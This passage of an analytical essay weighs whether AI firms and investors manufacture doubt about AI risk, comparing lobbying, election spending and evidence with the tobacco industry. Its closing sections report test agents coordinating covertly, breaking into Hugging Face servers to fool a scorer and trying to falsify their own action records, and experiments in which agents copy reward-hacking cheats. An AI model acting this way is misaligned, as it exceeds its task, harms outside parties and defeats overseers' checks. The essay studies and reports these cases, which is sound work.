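Other critics see AI companies' warnings as advertising, since a program powerful enough to end civilisation could presumably also do routine office work. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, compares AI companies with tobacco firms and others that lied to sell products, and thinks that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public. Guest also draws on an older argument that people attribute intelligence to computers but would never attribute it to a television set. Warnings about superhuman machines could encourage that belief. But Guest's case that the deception is deliberate depends mostly on how other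 industries have behaved and on company funding of research. Proof would look like the reverse of Yeaman's memo, with an executive privately admitting that the danger is smaller than the company says.

The third accusation is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Scott (2026) fears in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that government-backed management of the most advanced models would make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Anthropic already has its own ideas for legislation, and when one of its bills leaked in October 2026, the reaction put the company on the defensive, according to Gold (2026) in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

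Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals amount to regulatory capture. He says they would all benefit Anthropic, partly by making its existing testing and auditing practices compulsory for its rivals. He is especially doubtful about the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the staff around them would eventually apply for those jobs, while any who earned the same would be taking money from people invested in Anthropic's success.

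Karpf's objection that enforcement was missing became somewhat weaker in November, when Amodei asked for embedded evaluators to be part of federal law. Karpf's question about pay is still unanswered. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient with it, whether the company or the government wrote the rule.

### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects all three accusations. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

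He supports the first point with a survey of AI researchers and the views of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and estimated a 10% to 50% chance that AI would destroy humanity. The third winner, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Several people have also risked or given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought it was "gambling with our lives".

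Hinton was less of an outsider than Alexander suggests, since he had worked at Google, but he had just resigned when he gave his warning, so it was unlikely to be promotion for the company. This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear, though they may or may not use it. Hill and Knowlton used sincere sceptics, and an AI company could just as easily publicise sincere alarm when it suited.

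Alexander's second point is convincing about Amodei. In October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, Amodei discussed strategy with other people worried about superintelligence, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped organisations building AI could cooperate on safety. Altman also wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Both men expressed these concerns years before they had a product to sell, so the statements are unlikely to have been advertising.

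But some of Alexander's evidence counts against OpenAI. He quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei hired in 2017, who suggested that AI developers form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. The November 2026 proposal names Brockman as one of its two authors. He may well have changed his mind since 2017, but an argument from long-held beliefs can't show that he is sincere. Even for Amodei, it shows only that he believes in the danger. Someone can believe in a danger for years and still come to favour the remedy that suits their own company, which is roughly Karpf's complaint.

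The charge of foolishness also has considerable merit. Saying publicly that your product could be catastrophic invites regulation and lawsuits. The cigarette companies were so wary of this that they agreed not to advertise any brand as safer. Amodei, by contrast, wants safety to be something "on which AI companies compete". Executives who warned of extinction in the hope of lenient rules might also get strict ones. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block unsafe models.

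A risky strategy can still be profitable. Karpf points out that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slowdown. A reputation for caution can also attract customers. The misleading marketing of light cigarettes is a parallel from the tobacco industry, but Anthropic's reputation would be comparable only if its safeguards did not work and its managers knew it.

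Some people who take the danger very seriously accuse Amodei of playing it down. He has written that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Whether a warning is exaggerated depends on how large the danger is, not on the motives of the person giving it. Amodei did give a date for his fear about the internet. If models keep improving and nothing of the kind is even possible by September 2027, people will be able to say that he was wrong.

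### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Researchers can test part of Kayser-Bril's argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied how different accounts of AI risk affect people's concerns. DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. People who had read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

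This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which frightened people forget about discrimination. But Kayser-Bril was writing mainly about politicians. Although a reader can worry about two things without worrying less about either, a legislature has limited time and a minister can announce only so many priorities. An online experiment doesn't measure how issues compete for a place on a political agenda.

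The history of the AI Act does not settle the question either. Von der Leyen's speech came before the weakening that Kayser-Bril describes, but France and Germany also wanted lighter rules, to protect their own AI companies. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 also contains binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's first draft in 2021 lacked. If fear of catastrophe influenced the negotiations, it may have led to some rules being added as well as others being removed.

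### Which rules the companies supported

A better guide to a company's motives is whether it supports binding rules that would hurt its own business. A company using warnings as a distraction would be expected to keep them general and resist binding rules. One seeking regulatory capture would probably support rules that weigh more heavily on its rivals. A sincere company would be expected to sometimes support rules that go against its own interests. Opposition to a single bill proves little, because a sincere company may think the bill is badly written, so the company's whole record matters.

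The table gives positions up to November 2025 from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). SB 53 is the California law of September 2025 that requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Federal pre-emption means a national law that overrides state laws.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal pre-emption |
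|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Opposed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | No public position, but urged California not to add its own requirements | Supported it |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed it | A trade group representing Google opposed it | Called for federal leadership and warned against state rules |
| Meta | Lobbied against it | No public position | Supported it |
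| xAI | Musk, its head, supported it | No public position | No public position |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do badly on this test. Their leaders signed the extinction statement, and a year later both companies opposed SB 1047, the most prominent American bill on catastrophic risk. In 2023 OpenAI had also lobbied European officials to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses. This record fits Kayser-Bril's account quite well but fits regulatory capture less well, since a company hoping to use regulation against its rivals would presumably have wanted some regulation. Meta also opposed SB 1047, but its position was consistent, since it had not joined the other companies in warning of extinction.

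Anthropic does better, though it often had to give up little. It was the only AI developer listed among SB 53's supporters in an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the law mostly required things that Anthropic already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Support for a modest bill is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, and Karpf would expect it from a company trying to impose its own practices on everyone else.

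Two Illinois bills provided a sharper test in 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, under which a developer would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. The developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing this. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who called the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI replied that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill and supported another, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic would have faced this liability too, although it would probably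 have fallen harder on OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has far more ordinary users.

The two companies then backed SB 315, which Illinois's governor signed in July. Tokmakov (2026), in *The State AI Law War*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers' safety plans. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it can hardly be a way to crush small competitors. It is also unlikely to hurt large companies much, because the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and the requirements don't start until 2028. Massachusetts has since considered making developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic supported such a requirement, which set it against other large technology firms, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google,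 OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Pre-emption matters because a company can support a weak national law to get rid of stricter state ones. The federal cigarette warning of 1966 had that effect. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that could do the same. The Senate draft would also override state laws, but would give AI firms a legal duty of care in return. At OpenAI, policy chief Chris Lehane wants states to pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard, but Brockman helps to fund a super PAC that favours pre-emption (Stan, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, 2026). In a November essay quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei writes that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

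That position could cost an AI company more than any other these leaders have taken, because a company that caused a catastrophe could face ruinous claims. The speed limit is harder to judge, because it would restrain the fastest company but might also preserve its lead, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The most visible result of the warnings so far is a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI firms signed it with President Trump on 29 September and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

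Companies can also accept burdens that no law requires. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If so, the pause is better evidence than the extinction statement that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, although it followed the company's own failure.

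### Distant dangers and products on sale

A company can be candid about what its future models might do and still be defensive about the one it sells today. Altman signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. Two years later, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and said he had misused the product. The denial may be correct, but the earlier warning is not evidence either way. A plaintiff could use the admission of a fault in a current product to win a case, but could not use a statement about extinction.

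Social media companies defend their current products with an argument close to the tobacco industry's old one. Kayser-Bril reports that in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube told a court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. He thinks AI companies have given up this approach, but OpenAI's defence in the Raine case suggests they have done so only for distant risks.

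Amodei's September essay falls in between. He based his warning partly on the attack by OpenAI's agents and acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. His essay is much more specific than the 2023 statement, and no cigarette executive of the 1950s wrote anything comparable about his own company's research. However, these incidents happened while companies were testing their models, and admitting to them is easier than admitting that a product has injured a customer.

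Yeaman recognized in 1963 that a warning could protect the company that gave it, because smokers who had read it would have accepted the risk. A warning about extinction doesn't protect an AI company in this way, because the victims of an AI disaster might never have used the product or accepted its risk. SB 3444 would have provided that protection by law, and OpenAI supported the bill while warning that such disasters were possible.

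## The view that investors and political groups are the ones sowing doubt

According to the fourth view, organised doubt about AI risk exists, but most of it comes from investors, political groups and allied commentators, while the companies that train the models often admit the danger. Greg Brockman's activities suggest that these groups overlap. As OpenAI's president, he co-wrote the company's November 2026 proposal to limit how capable AI may become, but he is also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against strict AI regulation.

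### Leading the Future and its messages

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group wants light regulation and a single national standard. It pays for advertisements through two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It also funds a nonprofit called Build American AI.

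Most of its election advertising is not about AI risk. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, advertised in the same way.

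Build American AI does discuss AI, but it mainly argues that restraining it would do harm. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the group ran advertisements asking lawmakers for standards that would protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. A marketing agency working for the group offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to an article quoted by Obsolete, a publication about the AI industry. The group's director, Nathan Leamer, complained of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", in remarks to the New York Post quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. "Doomerism" implies that the warnings are exaggerated, but Leamer's main point was that America would fall behind, which someone can believe while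 accepting every finding about AI's risks.

*The Influence Machine* reports that a news site called The Wire by Acutus published 94 articles from late December 2025 without naming its editors or owner. PauseAI, which campaigns against the development of more powerful AI, received an email about "escalating anti-AI radicalism" from one of the site's journalists, "Michael Chen". The group says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen was an AI agent and that the trail of ownership "appears to lead back to OpenAI". PauseAI is an interested party, and its claim about ownership is tentative. If the trail does lead to OpenAI, the site's articles would resemble the reports on advertising bans that British American Tobacco wrote for others to publish.

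### The reaction to Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was "acting responsibly". Some former colleagues publicly agreed with him, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. His posts had 173 million views within three weeks.

Critics also responded quickly. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Parker Thayer, a researcher who said this was the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". As evidence, Thayer said that people known for warning about AI had spread the posts within minutes, and that Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence at about the same time. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier AI company, agreed and called it a "psy op". The Daily Wire objected that news reports left out how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic.

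Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, studied this reaction for the newsletter Model Republic. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence and reason to do the most good, is a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. These arguments had been made before, but each surged just after Coxon resigned and Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies.

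Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and two other political groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The posts were public and many of the accounts belonged to known people and organisations, so this is reasonably good evidence of who took part, but much weaker evidence that they were working together. Johnston selected the accounts because they had joined the backlash, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of all sceptics have ties to the industry. A simpler explanation for the surge is that a post with 173 million views gave people with opinions on AI a reason to express them in the same week.

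Thayer had made the same inference about the other side, treating quick support for Coxon as a sign of planning. Anyone who finds that unconvincing has reason to be cautious about Johnston's version too. Some of the most active accounts in his data had no known industry tie, including those of Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". Jim Stewartson, who is on the left, dismissed safety fears as industry hype. If some people post such arguments without being paid, others could be doing so too.

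Shared wording would be better evidence of coordination than shared opposition, because people who independently dislike the same bill rarely choose the same phrases. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. Similar posts could come from either payment or a shared briefing, and only contracts or bank records would show which.

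The attacks Johnston describes mostly target the people giving the warnings, an approach Hill and Knowlton thought short-sighted in 1953. But it has one advantage for an industry, since a critic who persuades the public that METR is a political group doesn't have to find a mistake in any of its tests.

Johnston reports that Donald Trump made the plainest denial, calling fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and that the White House reposted a call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Frontier AI companies have also joined the attacks on safety groups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and the White House adviser David Sacks separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaire backers.

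### The sceptics' own case

Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* reports that leading investors in OpenAI argue the fears are misplaced. They may well be wrong, and they would lose money if governments slowed AI down. But no known document comparable to Yeaman's memo shows Andreessen or Horowitz privately accepting the danger. Without that private acceptance, their public statements are self-interested opinion and fail one of the four tests for manufactured doubt.

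Brockman is harder to classify. As OpenAI's president, he presumably has access to its test results, so he could both know about the dangers and pay for a campaign. Whether he counts as denying those dangers depends on what Leading the Future says on his behalf, and it has mostly opposed rules without denying risks.

Some sceptics distinguish sincere worry from campaigning. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by deeplearning.ai, respects people who honestly fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. The complaint is fair and applies equally to a group that pays influencers to talk about China.

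Others share Karpf's worry about regulatory capture and argue that new rules would protect today's largest companies from competition. The argument is stronger against costly licences and audits than against rules that exempt small developers. It also suits venture capital firms, which make money by backing new companies.

### Who funds the safety groups

The sceptics' most specific accusation is about money. In a post on X, Bass (2026) pointed to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic and put the shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. Bass says the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. He also says the foundation's money supports METR, which Amodei had proposed as an outside evaluator, and the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalism about AI. Bass concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's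 payroll". Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge in a Washington Examiner article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

If Bass is right about the money, there is a conflict of interest. A foundation with most of its wealth in Anthropic shares gets richer when Anthropic does well, and an evaluator that depends on the foundation's grants might hesitate to publish findings that could ruin the company. The Grey Hoodie paper made the same argument about professors and technology companies. But "payroll" is an exaggeration, because the evaluator would be receiving grants from a shareholder, not wages from Anthropic.

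The direction of the bias is also unclear. A funder who wanted to protect Anthropic's share price would want gentle evaluations, yet Bass complains that the network is too alarming. He argues that alarm is good publicity for the models and brings favourable regulation closer. By that reasoning, both mild and harsh findings would help Anthropic, so no result METR could publish would count against the accusation. Coxon's posts also don't fit the theory well, since he accused Anthropic itself of recklessness.

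Some published totals of donor money are too broad to measure spending on AI safety. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* adds $5.9 billion that donors have spent to $37.8 billion that they have pledged, and the conservative group says the money also goes to "left-of-center causes". Even a smaller figure shows that safety groups are well funded. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits over a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

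The same questions about interest, disclosure and paid publicity can be put to both camps.

| | Opponents of strict regulation | Supporters of stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Investors and executives could lose from strict rules. | Anthropic could gain from rules that suit it, and some large donors own its shares. |
| Disclosure | Leading the Future names its donors, but Build American AI does not have to. | Public First's super PACs get much of their money from a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. |
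| Paid publicity | An agency offered influencers $5,000 a video to warn about China. | ControlAI, a British group, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views. |

Supporters of safeguards demand transparency from AI companies but disclose less about their own funding than one might expect. Their nonprofit, Public First Action, had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Transfers had reached $24.3 million by November 2026, according to Koltai's figures. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million on the condition that the money not go towards elections. This condition has limited effect, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

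Leading the Future's openness also has limits. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

Transformer has an interest of its own, because the Tarbell Center publishes it. Leamer has used this to dismiss its reporting, in a statement quoted in Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Tarbell says its donors have no control over what its journalists write, according to Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Readers can't check that directly, but the article on Public First Action embarrassed Transformer's own side, which makes it more credible. A comparison like Barnes and Bero's, between groups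 with and without these donors, would be a better test than tracing the funding alone.

### What the election money bought

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections differ widely because they include different things. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives the broadest total, while *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) count spending on campaigns.

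| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups on both sides | Over $180 million |
| Koltai | Leading the Future's funding from Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans | $125 million |
| Sataua | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Sledge | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries | $50.7 million |
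| Hashim and Irwin | Spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates up to mid-October | $28.4 million |

The first figure includes Anthropic's donations, so it doesn't measure only the money spent campaigning against regulation. Adding the rows would count many dollars twice, once when a donor gave them and again when a super PAC spent them.

The two networks spent $21.3 million of their primary money on the congressional candidacy of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI. Leading the Future opposed him, and Public First spent more supporting him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

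After that the networks became more cautious. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

The AI industry's largest bet on a competitive race in November failed. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But Public First also spent $857,000 on a Republican in Florida who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. It did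 better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican who lost his seat, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

These results are poor evidence of what voters believe about AI risk. Democrats did well generally, and much of the anger was about data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night. Someone who objects to a data centre next door may have no opinion about whether AI could escape human control.

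The campaigns also didn't try very hard to change such opinions. A super PAC that helps elect a sympathetic legislator with advertisements about MAGA can block a bill without persuading anyone that AI is safe. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggests that this may be why the groups supported candidates in safe seats, since a few allies in Congress can be enough to stop regulation. The cigarette companies also bought this ordinary kind of political influence. It can delay a law as effectively as manufactured doubt, but better evidence of harm is less likely to defeat it.

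### A divided industry and the prospects for doubt

After the 1953 agreement, smokers who distrusted one cigarette company would have heard much the same from the others. AI companies and investors, by contrast, are paying for opposing campaigns, and Amodei has personally given $1 million to Public First's network. The business ethics scholar Kirsten Martin said in *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* that when a major company accepts regulation, "it makes everyone in the industry look selfish".

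OpenAI is also divided internally. According to Hashim and Irwin, Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from the company's staff. A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted donating to it at all. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed slowing the most advanced AI development. No similar staff revolt disturbed the cigarette companies' united front in the 1950s.

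Official scepticism has also been unstable. In June 2025 the Trump administration took the word "safety" out of the name of the government's AI institute. Less than a year later, as agencies confronted what new models could do to computer security, the mood had become "something that resembles a mild panic", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Trump's "hoax" post came after that, but by the end of September he had signed a safety accord with six AI firms.

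A campaign of denial is therefore unlikely to last forty years in AI while a leading company keeps contradicting it. But a divided industry can produce confusion without anyone planning it. The goal of the 1969 tobacco proposal was "establishing a controversy", and AI already has one between two rich camps that accuse each other of buying experts. A voter who learns that both sides have funders with a stake in the outcome may discount them equally, even if one has much better evidence.

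The division also protects the public only where the companies' interests differ. Anthropic can fund warnings about future models partly because it markets itself as the careful company. But all the large developers sell chatbots, and they would all face lawsuits if research showed that long chatbot conversations caused psychological harm. Anthropic's support for liability in Illinois suggests that the companies have not yet united on that subject, but a shared denial would be most useful to them there.

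## Whether the evidence on AI risk is as strong as the evidence on smoking was

The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was already strong when the cigarette executives met in December 1953. Large studies of hospital patients had linked the two, and tar from smoke had given mice skin cancers, though nobody had yet published a cohort study. By January 1964 the evidence was overwhelming. The Surgeon General's committee had seven cohort studies and 29 case-control studies, all of which linked smoking with lung cancer, and Cornfield's group had shown that a hidden cause would have to be implausibly strong to explain the link.

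Claims about AI risk rest on more varied evidence than claims about smoking did. Some people point to harm that AI systems have already done, some to behaviour that researchers have produced in tests, and some forecast a catastrophe that has never happened. A company that denied a well-documented incident would be resisting strong evidence, but it might have good reason to doubt a forecast of human extinction.

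### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with OpenAI's test of tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had done so. Some tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's designers had not intended.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and tens of thousands of their messages. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

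OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but all of them could install software from the same internal store. One agent left messages there by creating folders, and others with impossible tasks began to reply. About 1,200 agents eventually posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not use them because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so ordinary cheating would have worked.

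The agents therefore worked hard to fool a check that did not exist. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the platform's servers and looking for clues about the scorer. About 700 agents took part. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway.

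The evidence of what caused this one event is better than any study could provide for one smoker's cancer. The transcripts record what the agents did, and Hugging Face's account matches them on when the company cut the agents off. Anyone who still claimed that AI agents never attack outsiders without instructions would be denying strong evidence.

The attack is much weaker evidence of how often such incidents happen. Doll and Hill's 649 male patients had each fallen ill separately, whereas these agents recruited and directed one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Statistically, the attack is therefore closer to one case than to 700. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent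 root cause investigations*, but nobody has a reliable count of how many agents ran without incident over the same period.

The damage was also slight compared with what people fear from AI. The early studies of smoking counted cancers and deaths, which were the harm in dispute. A break-in is more like the abnormal tissue that pathologists found in smokers' lungs, which may or may not lead to something worse. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because that was outside the agreed scope. The agents' main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The incident is therefore better evidence about the systems companies are developing than about the ones they sell.

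### Vaid's experiments on cheating

An experimenter can decide what each agent sees, which nobody could do at Hugging Face. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this control to study how reward hacking spreads. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and wrote down the design and predictions for each experiment beforehand.

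Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular ones, and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

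| What the agents saw | Share that cheated | Comparison group | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| One accepted cheat (GPT-4.1) | 86% | None | 9% |
| One accepted cheat (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 58% | None | 17% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation | 70% | A new problem, after an empty record | 32% |
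| A cheating neighbour, in networks of 256 agents | 44% | No cheating neighbour | 2% |

The comparison in the first row could be confounded, because some problems may have tempted more agents to cheat, and teammates would then have cheated together without copying each other. Vaid addressed this in later experiments by planting the record and changing one feature of it at a time. Across ten comparisons, the odds of cheating were 119 times as high among agents that saw an accepted cheat (95% confidence interval 72 to 197). The odds ratio for smoking among Doll and Hill's London men was about 14. However, odds ratios exaggerate differences when the outcome is as common as cheating was in Vaid's experiments.

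The effect was strong, but it varied with the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a teammate. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The link between smoking and lung cancer varied much less from study to study.

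### The objection that tests are contrived

In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims that conflict with those of the people it works for. They argued that many of the tests were contrived and that researchers read too much into the results. If a researcher tells a model to pursue a goal above everything else and leaves it an obvious way to deceive someone, its deception may show only that it follows instructions. They compared the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and credited the animals with human traits.

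Later work has answered the complaint about anecdotes fairly well, at least for cheating. Vaid used control groups and large samples, and the AI readers that checked suspected cheats were not told which group an agent belonged to. He suspected that agents treated an accepted cheat as permission, so he showed them the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. This result is better evidence of why the agents cheated than their own written reasons, which can leave out the real causes. But 68% is still a lot of copying, and he accepts that the agents may also have cheated because they saw a method in the record that worked.

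The complaint about contrived settings still applies to Vaid's experiments. Every problem had a deliberately broken test, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat. The Hugging Face attack is less open to this complaint, because OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks by accident and nobody planted the message board. But it happened during a hacking test, so the agents' instructions already pointed them towards breaking into things.

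Neither is a clear example of scheming. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. But all the reasoning the investigators saw was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Interpretations of motive can also change. The Decoder reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, but METR later concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

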